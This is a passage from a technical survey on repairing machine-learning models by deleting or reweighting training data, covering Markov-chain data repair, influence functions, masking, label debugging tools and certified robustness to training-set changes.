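The weight of 98 in the second row looks like a misprint for 9.8. With 9.8, the three groups that begin with a move to the left add up to 98, the same total as the three that begin with a move to the right. The mistake seems to have affected the calculation too, because the formula for data repair gives an initial probability of slowing down of 0.43, whereas the trained chain's value was 0.18. With the weight corrected, the formula starts at 0.17, and removing about 8% of the log would be enough to meet the specification. Ghosh and colleagues also report that data repair fails if fewer than 20% of the records may be dropped,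 which fits the printed weight but not the corrected one.

### The sensor network

The second experiment, published in 2018, concerns nine wireless sensors in a 3 by 3 grid. A message starts at node n33, in the row nearest the field under observation, and has to pass from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches n11, next to the base station. The probability that a node ignores a message differs between nodes, and the probability that it forwards one is fixed. The specification limits the expected number of forwarding attempts.

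With a limit of 100 attempts, the trained model passed. With a limit of 40 it failed, so Ghosh and colleagues used model repair to lower the probability of ignoring a message by 0.045 at the field and station nodes and by 0.04 elsewhere. With a limit of 19, the solver reported that model repair was infeasible, so they turned to data repair.

In the data, 40% of the forwarding records show a success and 60% a failure. At n11 and at n32, a node near the source, half of the records show the node ignoring the message. Data repair has three unknowns, which this study again calls p, q and r:

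forwarding succeeds: 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6p)

n11 ignores the message: 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q)

n32 ignores the message: 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r).

Each unknown is a ratio of two weights. For forwarding, p is the weight on failures divided by the weight on successes. For the two nodes, q and r are the weight on records of a node accepting the message divided by the weight on records of it ignoring the message. The solver returned p = 0.00001, q = 18.8129 and r = 18.813:

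| Probability | Before | After | Unfavourable records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding succeeds | 0.4 | 0.999985 | 1 in 100,000 |
| n11 ignores the message | 0.5 | 0.050 | About 1 in 19 |
| n32 ignores the message | 0.5 | 0.050 | About 1 in 19 |

The last column assumes that all favourable records stay, which is the cheapest way to achieve these ratios.

Here again, the text describes the weights as probabilities of dropping records, but the formula works only if they are probabilities of keeping them. If p were a ratio of dropping probabilities, a value of 0.00001 would mean that successes were 100,000 times as likely to be dropped as failures, and the retrained network would forward hardly anything.

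The repair therefore discards nearly all records of failed forwards, which make up 60% of the forwarding records, and about 95% of the records in which n11 or n32 ignored a message. It's hard to see these as a few corrupt points in an otherwise sound log. If the failures came from weak radio links, the deployed network will need as many attempts as before, even if the repaired model predicts fewer.

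### Was the comparison with model repair fair?

In both studies, data repair succeeded where model repair had failed, and Ghosh and colleagues cite the lane-change case as a reason to have both methods. But deleting records changes only a Markov model's transition probabilities, so model repair could produce the same chain if it were free to change the same probabilities by the same amounts. The exception is a deletion that removes a transition altogether, because their version of model repair cannot remove transitions. No transition disappeared in either study, so model repair must have failed because of limits on what it could change, or because the solver missed a solution.

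In the sensor network, model repair could change only the probabilities of ignoring a message, so the forwarding probability stayed at 0.4. A node that keeps trying until a forward succeeds therefore needs an average of 2.5 attempts per hop, however rarely its neighbours ignore messages. Data repair could raise the forwarding probability almost to 1, which cuts the average to about one attempt. Model repair could have reproduced the data-repaired model exactly if it had used three correction variables, one for forwarding and one for each of the two nodes.

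The lane-change study had the same imbalance, with two correction variables for model repair and eight weights for data repair. This time, Ghosh and colleagues also tested model repair with a variable for every transition, and it succeeded. Their patent application describes a different order of work from the papers. If a small model repair fails, the engineer first allows larger changes to the model, and turns to the data if that seems preferable. Under that procedure, the third requirement would not have called for data repair.

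Neither study compared the two methods fairly, which would require giving both control over the same probabilities, then measuring how much each repair changes and how well the repaired model predicts new data. The studies also didn't plant known errors in the data and count how many the repair removed, although this would have been easy with the driving records, which came from a simulator. Both experiments show that the calculation can produce a model that meets the specification, but they provide no evidence that it finds corrupt records.

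### When the solver stops too early

Nonlinear solvers usually search from a starting point and stop when no small step improves the result. The solution may then be only a *local optimum*, which is better than everything near it but worse than something further away. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in model repair.

Their own lane-change data provide an example. In both the 2018 paper and the patent application, the stated cost function favors a larger sum of squared kept weights. If each of the eight groups counts once, the reported solution scores 3.03, since three groups have weight 1 and a fourth has weight 0.18. Another repair keeps six groups whole, gives weight 0.00001 to the drives that began moving left and then slowed down, and gives weight 0.67 to those that began moving right and then slowed down. This repair also meets the requirement, with a probability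 of 0.099, and scores 6.45. It removes about the same total weight as the reported repair but leaves twice as many groups untouched.

A solver can get stuck at the reported solution because small steps towards the better one make the objective worse. Each step restores a little of another group but reduces the 0.18 slightly. Because the weights are squared, the gain from a tiny weight is too small to offset the loss, so only a large step improves the objective.

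The same problem affects a result of "infeasible". Bartocci and colleagues start their search at zero change. If the search finds nothing, they call the repair problem *locally* infeasible, and the analyst has to start again from another point or prove that no solution exists. They give a method for such proofs, based on a second optimisation problem derived from the first. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching either of two states is (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3), where v is the only correction variable. Its minimum is 2/3, at v = 0, so no repair can bring it lower. Ghosh and colleagues report that the solver found the third driving requirement and the limit of 19 attempts infeasible, but they don't give a proof of this kind.

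A false "infeasible" matters more in their procedure than it would elsewhere, because it sends the engineer on to delete data.

### How far the method scales

The difficulty depends mainly on the number of groups the records fall into, since each group needs one weight, rather than on the number of records. If each record describes a single step, a chain with 50 possible transitions needs at most 50 weights, whether the log holds a thousand records or a billion. If each record is a whole drive, as in the lane-change study, every distinct route is its own group, and the number of routes can grow very quickly with their length.

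The formulas can also grow very quickly. Removing a state with ten incoming and ten outgoing transitions can create a hundred new ones, each with its own fraction. A polynomial of degree 10 in 10 unknowns can have 184,756 terms, and one of degree 20 in 20 unknowns can have about 138 billion. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues still listed more scalable repair algorithms as future work.

Results from complexity theory suggest that better algebra will not remove the difficulty in general. *Parameter synthesis* means finding values for a Markov model's unknowns that make it meet a requirement. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved that for chains with "at least" or "at most" requirements, this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a root. Such problems are complete for the *existential theory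 of the reals*, which asks whether real numbers exist that satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. They are at least as hard as the NP-hard problems in the previous examples, such as finding the fewest points to drop for a linear classifier, and may well be harder. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, the result holds even when the chain has no loops and the threshold is one half.

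However, the difficulty of the problem depends heavily on the number of unknowns. Junges and colleagues cite an earlier result that the problem takes only polynomial time for chains with any fixed number of parameters. A repair with two correction variables, or three groups of truck records, is therefore manageable in principle even in a chain with many states, but the result doesn't offer the same assurance for a repair with separate weights for hundreds of transitions.

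These theorems cover parametric chains in general, but data repair produces chains of a special kind, so some of its questions are easier. For example, if the only requirement is that the car eventually reach safety, and the engineer may delete anything, one recording of a car reaching safety is enough to show that a repair exists, because a chain trained on that recording alone is certain to reach safety. Such a repair would be useless in practice. The engineer wants the repair that deletes the least data, or one that stays within a limit on deletions, and this argument doesn't help find either.

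Junges and colleagues restrict their analysis to transition probabilities that are polynomials, partly because a ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero. This problem can arise in data repair, where the probabilities are always ratios and the denominator becomes zero when the engineer deletes every record of a transition out of some state.

Junges and colleagues list several tools for parameter synthesis: the general model checkers PRISM and Storm, and the specialised programs PARAM and PROPhESY. These tools normally assume that no transition probability falls to zero, which suits giving examples fractional weights better than deleting them outright. Some methods try to show that every value in a region of parameter values meets the requirement. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) takes this approach, which could help an engineer choose a repair that still meets the requirement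 after rounding. The problem is still hard in general, at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots exactly, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

In *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Chen, Hahn and colleagues considered an exact solution infeasible for decision processes and used approximate methods instead. One method divides the parameter space into regions and computes bounds on each, splitting a region when its bounds are too loose. Another samples parameter values and searches for a small repair among them. Their assessment still holds after the 2018 reduction to a set of nonlinear problems, since each of those problems can itself be too hard to solve exactly. Sampling could be adapted to data repair by drawing weights for the groups of records, retraining with each set of weights and checking the resulting model. The engineer could trust the check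 on any model that passes, but would not know how many more records the repair removed than necessary.

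## How are the points to drop found in other kinds of model?

For a Markov chain, model checking gives a formula that links the records to the requirement. Text classifiers and neural networks rarely have such a formula, so engineers estimate what each deletion would do and then retrain to see whether the estimates were good enough. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Express the violated requirement as a number that has to cross a threshold.
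2. Estimate how far deleting each training point would move that number.
3. Delete the points with the most helpful estimates until the predicted total crosses the threshold.
4. Retrain the model and compute the number again.
5. If it still misses the threshold, make new estimates and delete more points.

For the truck, the number is x, the probability of eventually reaching safety, and the threshold is 0.99. With s safe records and c collisions, x = s/(s + c), and its derivative with respect to c is −s/(s + c)². Deleting one collision should therefore raise x by about 180/185², or 0.0053. Deleting a safe record should lower x by about 0.0001, and deleting a record of continued following should have no effect. Since x is 0.0170 below the threshold, the estimated number of collisions to delete is 3.2, rounded up to four. After four deletions, the estimated value of x is 0.9940 and the true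 value is 0.9945.

### The influence function

The derivative in the truck example is a simple *influence function*, a first-order estimate of how a trained model would change if one training point had more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses it to find the training texts that led to a classifier's decision.

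The general formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the learner minimises R(θ), the average loss L over N training examples plus a penalty on large parameters. At the minimum θ̂, the gradient of R is zero. If one example z gets an extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a new point θ_ε, where

∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

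H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply R curves around its minimum. Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/N. If f is the number the engineer wants to move, then

change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, which is small if the model already fits that example well. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a shift of the parameters, which is largest in directions where R is nearly flat. The first factor converts the shift into a change in f. The engineer computes the product of the first two factors once, and each training example then requires only one dot product.

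The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that H has an inverse. Yang and colleagues ensure that H has an inverse by requiring a twice-differentiable, strongly convex objective, which has exactly one minimum. The number f must also be differentiable, so they use the predicted probability of a class rather than the predicted label, which jumps from one value to another. The formula keeps H fixed at its value for the full data set. For a group of deletions, Yang and colleagues add up the individual estimates, as though each point were the only one removed.

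### Flipping a single prediction

Yang and colleagues look for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would reverse a classifier's decision about one test text. Their classifier is logistic regression with a squared penalty, which meets the assumptions above. It receives each text either as a bag of words, which records its words but not their order, or as a vector computed by the neural network BERT. The five tasks each have 6,920 to 18,000 training texts.

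Their one-pass algorithm estimates how much deleting each training text would change the predicted probability and sorts the texts by that estimate. It then adds texts to the set until the predicted probability crosses the decision threshold. If it runs out of texts first, it returns nothing.

The iterative algorithm starts from the set of texts found by the one-pass algorithm and adjusts the parameters to approximate a model trained without them. It then recomputes the estimates for those texts and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, after 2.3 passes on average.

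| Task and features | Average set, one-pass | Average set, iterative | Iterative: set found | Iterative: prediction flips after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, words | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades, words | 352 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essay grades, BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Joy or sadness, words | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
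| Joy or sadness, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech, words | 808 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets, words | 345 | 177 | 99% | 91% |
| Tweets, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

For tweets with BERT features, the iterative algorithm found a set to remove for 90% of all test tweets, but retraining without the set flipped the prediction for only 68% of all test tweets. About one predicted repair in four failed, even though influence functions suit this kind of model best. Removing the larger sets found by the one-pass algorithm flipped the prediction for 73%. Both algorithms stop as soon as the predicted probability crosses the threshold, so a small error in the estimate can leave the retrained model on the wrong side. A smaller set leaves less margin for such errors. An engineer who wants a working repair could delete somewhat more texts than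 the estimate calls for, retrain, and then try to put some back.

The figures for essays are low for a different reason. The algorithm seldom found a set to remove, but when it did, removing the set nearly always worked. A failed search doesn't prove that no such set exists, because the search relies on the same estimates.

Some sets were tiny. In one case, the model did not give an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, although the reference grade was an A. Removing a single training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have reversed the decision. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student could use such a finding to contest a grade.

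Flipping a prediction is a small case of data repair. The specification is a single inequality requiring the probability for this text to lie on the other side of the threshold. A safety requirement usually covers many inputs at once. Suppose a braking controller must slow the car at every distance below 20 metres. The repair must then improve the controller's worst response over all those distances. After a few deletions, the worst response may occur at a different distance, where the original estimates no longer apply. Yang and colleagues also put no limit on changes to other predictions, but an engineer who drops 569 tweets to correct one prediction would want to know which others changed.

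### Points that hide one another

Adding up individual effects can go badly wrong. Suppose the car learns to brake by fitting a line y = bx, where x is the speed at which it is closing on the truck and y is its change in speed. The specification requires b to be negative, so that the car slows down as it closes in. The log contains ten sound records with x = 1 and y = −1, and two faulty ones with x = 10 and y = 10. Least squares gives

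b = Σxy/Σx² = (−10 + 200)/(10 + 200) = 0.90,

and the model fails. Without one of the faulty records, b is 90/110, or 0.82. Each faulty record thus seems to be worth a reduction of 0.09, and adding the two effects predicts b = 0.73 with both gone. In fact, deleting both gives b = −1.

Either faulty record alone keeps the fitted line almost as high as both do together, an effect statisticians call *masking*. The influence formula misses this because it holds the Hessian fixed. The Hessian here is proportional to Σx², which is 210 for the full log but only 10 for the sound records. The formula divides by 210 instead of 10, so it underestimates the joint effect by a factor of 21. Deleting any sound record would raise b, so a one-pass search would run out of helpful deletions and conclude that no repair exists, although deleting the two faulty records is enough.

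*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* proves that as any pair of points moves far away together, the sum of their individual effects shrinks to zero, while their joint effect generally doesn't. The study also tested several search methods on regressions in which removing less than 1% of the data reverses the sign of a coefficient. In one artificial data set, 1,000 points follow a falling trend and ten distant points turn the overall trend upwards. Methods that add individual effects picked a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive even after refitting without them.

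The additive methods also failed on two real data sets. In measurements of gene activity in 65,539 mouse brain cells, removing 172 cells changes the slope relating two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods could remove up to 656 cells and still failed to reverse the sign. In a sample of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, removing three sales turns the estimated effect of pool area on price from positive to negative, which the additive methods also missed.

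But these methods often succeed on other data. The same study cites Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who applied influence functions to a microcredit trial of over 16,500 households and found 15 households whose removal gives a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

Influence functions can identify the wrong point even when there is only one to delete. In another artificial example, one point lies a million units from the rest and pulls the regression line almost exactly through itself. Its residual is therefore close to zero, and so is its influence score, although removing it changes the slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. Computing the exact effect of each single deletion solves this problem but not masking.

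### Deleting one point at a time

The usual remedy for masking is to delete the most influential point, refit the model, recompute all the effects and repeat. In the braking example, b is 0.82 after the first deletion. Deleting the second faulty record would now lower b by 1.82, so the method deletes it next, and the model passes. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that this method finds the best pair in certain cases where two points' effects cancel each other, if the most influential single point belongs to that pair.

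In the tests reported in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, greedy deletion with exact effects was the only method that never failed. It found the 172 cells, the three house sales, and the one sparrow whose removal reverses a coefficient in a study of birds' body measurements. The optimisation methods of Moitra and Rohatgi and of Freund and Hopkins missed the sparrow.

Greedy deletion was also fast, taking 76 seconds on artificial data with 75,000 records and 50 variables. Adding exact individual effects took 0.05 seconds, and Moitra and Rohatgi's method took about an hour. Greedy deletion's speed depends on a shortcut that gives the exact effect of deleting one point from a linear regression without refitting. For most other models, the engineer would have to retrain once for every remaining point before each deletion, or use influence estimates instead.

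Greedy deletion can still fail. Moitra and Rohatgi constructed an example in which nearly all the points have the same value of the explanatory variable, so they give no information about the slope. A few outliers determine the slope, and they lie exactly on the fitted line. Deleting one of them therefore leaves the fit unchanged, and the greedy method has no basis for choosing it. But deleting all the outliers leaves the slope undetermined, so zero fits as well as any other value.

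*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* reports no realistic data on which greedy deletion with exact effects failed, but it considers only deletions of up to 1% of the data. Moitra and Rohatgi allowed larger deletions. In regressions of Boston house values on pairs of features, some of their estimates of the number of points to remove were up to three times better than the greedy method's. They also found fragile results that the greedy method classed as stable, and they certified that other results would hold if half the data were removed.

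The published repair of the lane-change controller removed about 37% of the log's weight, far beyond the range in which greedy deletion has worked well. For a deletion that large, the greedy method may find a set that makes the retrained model meet the specification but is much larger than necessary.

### Starting from examples known to be right

Many engineers can't write their requirement as a formula but can verify a few examples by hand. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses such examples, called trusted items, in place of a specification. Its method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes after which the learner predicts all the trusted items correctly. The retrained model must also agree with the changed labels on the training set. DUTI flags the examples it would relabel and proposes new labels, and an expert then checks them.

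Stated in this way, the task is a bilevel problem with a yes-or-no choice for every label. Zhang and colleagues relax it in three steps. They let each label be a mixture of classes, for instance 70% "hired" and 30% "not hired", and measure the cost as the share taken away from the original label. They replace the two agreement conditions with penalties, so the quantity to minimise becomes

loss on the trusted items + loss on the relabelled training set + γ × average share moved.

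Finally, they replace the training run with the equation that holds at its optimum, as Mei and Zhu did for attacks. Differentiating this equation shows how the model responds to a small change in any label, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust all the labels together.

The parameter γ sets the penalty for changing a label. DUTI starts with a high penalty and halves it repeatedly, so more labels change each time, until it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to inspect. The examples flagged earliest rank highest.

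Zhang and colleagues point out that influence functions, applied to the trusted items, are a first-order approximation to a simplified version of DUTI. In one experiment, they drew 100 points from a sine curve and corrupted 24 of them by turning one of the curve's peaks upside down, then placed three trusted items near one side of that peak. DUTI's top 25 suggestions included points across the whole peak, but influence functions flagged only points near the trusted items and missed half of the errors.

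The other experiments used real data with simulated errors:

| Data | Training examples | Trusted items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 40 | 96 |
| Adult incomes | 1,000 | 40 | 218 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 160 | 133 |

DUTI had the best overall balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms on all three data sets. For the digits, it proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 errors within 200 suggestions. Influence functions were almost as good at detecting which digits had wrong labels, but worse at proposing the correct labels.

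The test on digits is the most convincing because the true labels were known. For the loans, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on applicants over 25 and counted a label as wrong if it differed from that classifier's prediction. For the incomes, they did the same with a classifier trained on men. The loan and income results therefore show that DUTI can use 40 examples to recover the labels another model would assign, but those labels may not be the fair ones.

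The model can get a trusted item wrong even when every training label is correct. The learner may be too simple for the true pattern or so flexible that it fits noise, or the trusted item may lie far from all the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that DUTI flags correct labels in all three situations. Trusted items must also lie where the model goes wrong, since items it already predicts correctly can't reveal an error. DUTI retrains the learner at every step, so it could handle only a few thousand examples.

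Zhang and colleagues suggest combining trusted items with the logical specifications of Ghosh and colleagues, which they see as complementary. In the truck example, a formula could state how safe the car must be overall, and a few filmed and verified encounters could specify the right action in particular situations.

### Imagining other labels

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) deals with joint effects differently. It compares a training set to an election that one side wins by 56 votes to 45. No single voter decided the result, but any of the 56 could have decided it if some of the others had voted differently. The paper's tool, Psi, therefore considers many alternative labellings of the training set and scores each example by the probability, across these alternatives, that switching its label changes the outcome for the misclassified test point.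 Statisticians call this a *probability of sufficiency*. An example can score highly even if changing its label alone would make no difference in the actual training set.

Retraining for every alternative would take too long, so Psi records intermediate values from one real training run and uses them to approximate the others. Chakarov and colleagues systematically corrupted 10% of the labels in two real data sets, for example by giving a negative label to every film review that contained a certain word. With logistic regression, 58% of the examples Psi flagged in the film reviews had wrong labels, as did 70% of those it flagged in census data on income. With decision trees, all the flagged examples in both data sets had wrong labels. If examples had been flagged at random, about 10% would have had wrong labels.

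The two learners differ because logistic regression fits one boundary to the whole training set, so every example has a small effect on every prediction. A decision tree divides the data into regions, and only the examples in the same region as the test point affect its prediction, so far fewer examples are candidates for dropping.

Switching the flagged labels recovered part of the lost accuracy. On the reviews, the corruption had raised logistic regression's error on new data from 14% to 24%, and switching the labels lowered it to 19%. Psi did poorly when the errors were random and the data already noisy. On one artificial data set of that kind, only 11% of the examples Psi flagged for logistic regression had wrong labels. The added errors had hardly changed the classifier, so Psi had little effect to trace back to them. Any search that starts from a violated requirement has the same limit,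 because it can't trace errors that don't contribute to the violation.

### Complaints about totals and unfair results

Sometimes the violated requirement concerns a total rather than an individual prediction. A database user might run a query that counts the trucks a model recognised on a bridge, and find the total far too high without knowing which images the model got wrong. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, a system that takes complaints about query results and looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would resolve them.

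Rain's two search methods use influence functions, and the number of retraining runs they need grows only linearly. On four real data sets, Rain placed a larger share of the faulty examples near the top of its list than any method it was compared with. Ghosh and colleagues' definition of data repair already covers this problem, with the complaint as the specification, although Wu and colleagues believed they were the first to study it.

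Fairness requirements also concern totals, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) describes Gopher, a system that searches for groups of training examples that help explain a model's unfairness. It considers only groups above a minimum size and ranks them by score. It then works down the ranking, skipping any group that overlaps too much with one already chosen, until it has as many explanations as the user requested.

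Reporting describable groups makes the result much easier to check, because an engineer can investigate "all night-time records from sensor 3" more readily than 500 unrelated record numbers. However, the best describable group may contain more examples than the best arbitrary set. According to the paper, such groups may contain data errors or reflect historical bias, and standard cleaning methods such as outlier detection don't find them.

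### How accurate are the estimates for deep networks?

Deep networks break the assumptions behind influence functions, because their training objective isn't convex and training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. Researchers have developed many approximations for deep networks, called *training data attribution* methods. To test a method, they train the network on many random subsets of the data and check whether the method's scores predict the results.

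The standard measure is the *linear datamodeling score*. For each subset of the training data, the tester adds up the scores of its examples and records the output of a network trained on that subset. The measure is the rank correlation between the sums and the outputs, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

Even a perfect method can get a low score, because training the same network twice on the same data gives different results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise for three networks. For a small image classifier, randomness in training caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. The ratio was 0.19 for a BERT model that matches questions with answers and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2.

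If λ is this ratio and the tester averages R training runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). For the image classifier, a perfect method would reach a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with the usual five. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating its size, which takes as few as two runs per subset. Without such a correction, published scores for different networks are hard to compare.

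The effect of a single deletion is even harder to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examined a small network that predicts the properties of concrete. Removing one example changed the results so little, compared with the noise between training runs, that the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. The correlation became good only when the results were averaged over a very large number of runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), directly testing 50 single deletions on the smallest GPT-2 model took 2,550 training runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full data and 50 with one example missing.

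Attribution methods for deep networks also tend to assume that the effect of dropping several examples is the sum of their individual effects, an assumption that fails under masking. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the Hessian with a different calculation but still makes this assumption. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that such sums can discard information about joint effects.

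For example, suppose an engineer has two batches of city driving and two of motorway driving, and the car is safe only if it learns from at least one batch of each. Of the six ways to keep two batches, four make the car safe. Each batch appears in exactly two of those four pairs, so the batches should all get the same individual score. Adding the scores gives the same total for all six pairs, so the totals can't be used to identify the two unsafe ones.

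A high score on random subsets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because data repair deletes the examples with the most extreme estimates, and an estimate can be extreme because it is wrong. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a test that is closer to data repair because it removes the top-ranked examples and retrains the model.

For a deep network, attribution scores are more useful for shortlisting examples to delete than for deciding how many to delete. An engineer can remove groups of different sizes from the top of the list and retrain several times for each size. Comparing the results with those from removing random groups of the same sizes would show whether the ranking helped.

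## How can one know that the retrained model meets the specification?

A repair predicted to work can still fail, as about one in four did for one of Yang and colleagues' tweet classifiers. The engineer therefore has to check the retrained model, and the right check depends on what the engineer wants to claim.

The narrowest claim is that the learned chain, with its particular transition probabilities, satisfies the formula. A broader claim is that every model the training procedure could have produced, from another random seed or a slightly different log, satisfies it too. Passengers care about whether real cars that come up behind slow trucks end up safe at least 99 times in 100. A proof about the learned chain can't establish that, because the calculation uses only the chain.

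### Checking the retrained model

For Markov models, the engineer runs the model checker again to determine whether the learned model meets the specification. With four collision records deleted, the truck's Markov chain passes, eventually reaching safety with probability 0.9945.

The engineer should also check requirements that had nothing to do with the repair, since deleting records shifts every probability. Suppose the car must be safe within two steps with probability at least 0.99. In the repaired chain this probability is 0.9887, so the requirement is not met. If three steps are allowed, the probability is 0.9940, which is high enough.

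Neural networks are harder to check because a requirement usually covers infinitely many inputs. Suppose a tiny network sets the braking force y from the distance d to the truck, in metres:

h₁ = max(0, d), h₂ = max(0, d − 10), y = 3 − 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂.

The specification is that y is positive at every distance from 0 to 20 metres. *Interval bound propagation* pushes the whole range of distances through the network at once. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 20 and h₂ between 0 and 10, so y is at least 3 − 4 + 0 = −1. This bound proves nothing, because it combines h₁ = 20 with h₂ = 0, and no single distance gives both. If the engineer cuts the range into five stretches of four metres and repeats the calculation, the lower bounds are 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. All are positive, so the network brakes at every distance in the range. (The true minimum is 1.)

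A method for checking a model's properties is *sound* if it declares a property true only when it is true, and *complete* if it confirms every true property. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) uses "verification" only for methods that are both, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. Complete methods exist for neural networks, but many tools give up completeness to save computing time. Computing time is still a concern for incomplete methods. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer et al., 2026) speeds up one family of certification methods by removing neurons that stay active over the whole input region. In one formulation, this more than halved the computing time but made the bounds somewhat looser.

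Testing alone gives weaker assurance than formal verification. An engineer who runs the network at 1,000 distances knows how it behaves at those distances, but it could still fail somewhere between two of them. Testing gives statistical evidence at best, and only if the tested inputs are a random sample of the ones the car will encounter.

A proof or test applies to only one set of weights. Retraining the truck chain on the same data always gives the same result, because the learner only counts and divides. Neural network training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a different seed gives a different network. An engineer who has verified one network can deploy those exact weights, but a network trained from another seed needs its own check. Even if the networks from ten random seeds all pass, up to 26% of all seeds could still produce networks that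 fail (at 95% confidence).

One way to avoid repeated checks is to build the property into the model class. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves that one kind of network layer stays monotone at every step of training, whatever the data, loss or optimiser. This guarantee covers the training procedure, but it comes from restricting the model rather than repairing the data.

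### Proofs that cover many training sets

The repaired truck log holds 180 safe records, one collision and 15 records of continued following. The retrained chain would still pass after any 81 deletions. In the worst case, all the deleted records are safe ones. With n of them gone, x is (180 − n)/(181 − n), which is at least 0.99 as long as n is at most 81. But if the log is missing a single collision, the correct value of x is 180/182, or about 0.989, and the chain fails. It also fails if one of the safe records should have been a collision, since 179/181 is also about 0.989.

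A guarantee about the training procedure therefore covers only the errors on its list. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives a language for writing such lists. The engineer can allow for up to m missing records, up to l wrong labels and up to k fake records, combine these errors, and restrict each to a particular group. In one example, up to 1% of the women in a personnel file may have wrongly received a bad evaluation. With 1,000 women, that allows more than 10²³ versions of the file, far too many to retrain on one by one.

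Their method and its predecessor, Antidote, run the learner once on the whole family of data sets. Antidote, a tool Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019), tries to prove that a decision tree's answer for one input stays the same no matter which n or fewer training points are removed.

In a small example, a decision tree is trained on 13 numbers, each labelled black or white. The tree can split the numbers only once, and the best split is whether a number is at most 10. Nine training points are at most 10, and seven of them are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. There are 92 ways to remove at most two of the 13 points, and "at most 10" remains a best split in all of them. The share of white points on that side ranges from 5/7 to 1, always more than half, so the tree classifies 5 as white in every case. Proving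 this requires only counts and ranges.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on real data, using 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. For decision trees at most two questions deep, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test classifications would not change if any 64 training images were removed. Each proof covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets and took about 800 seconds on average.

These proofs also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest repair. If no removal of up to 64 images can change a classification, a repair meant to change it must delete at least 65.

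The 62 test images without a proof may or may not be vulnerable, because the method is incomplete. The truck log shows how a correct calculation can fail to prove a true result. Suppose one record may be missing, and an engineer bounds the numerator and denominator of s/(s + c) separately. The numerator is at least 179 and the denominator at most 181, which gives only x ≥ 0.989, so the engineer can't prove that the chain survives even one deletion, although it survives 81. The bound is too loose because the calculation lets s be 179 in the numerator and 180 in the denominator. Writing x as 1/(1 + c/s) avoids this because s appears only once.

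Tracking more possibilities separately gives more proofs but takes longer. For black-and-white versions of the images and trees with up to three questions, Antidote's detailed method proved 52 cases at an average of 32 seconds, while its coarse method proved 15 at an average of 0.7 seconds. Both methods work on one input at a time, so for a specification like "brakes at every distance below 20 metres", an engineer would have to extend the proof to the whole range.

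### Linear models trained on uncertain records

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Jiongli Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents Zorro, a system for records whose values are uncertain. Zorro bounds the coefficients and predictions of every linear model that the possible versions of the data could produce.

Zorro writes each uncertain value as a midpoint plus a multiple of an unknown ε between −1 and 1. An age known only to lie between 18 and 120 becomes 69 + 51ε. A set described by linear expressions of this kind is called a *zonotope*. If two quantities depend on the same uncertain value, the same ε appears in both, so the calculation keeps track of how they vary together, which separate intervals do not.

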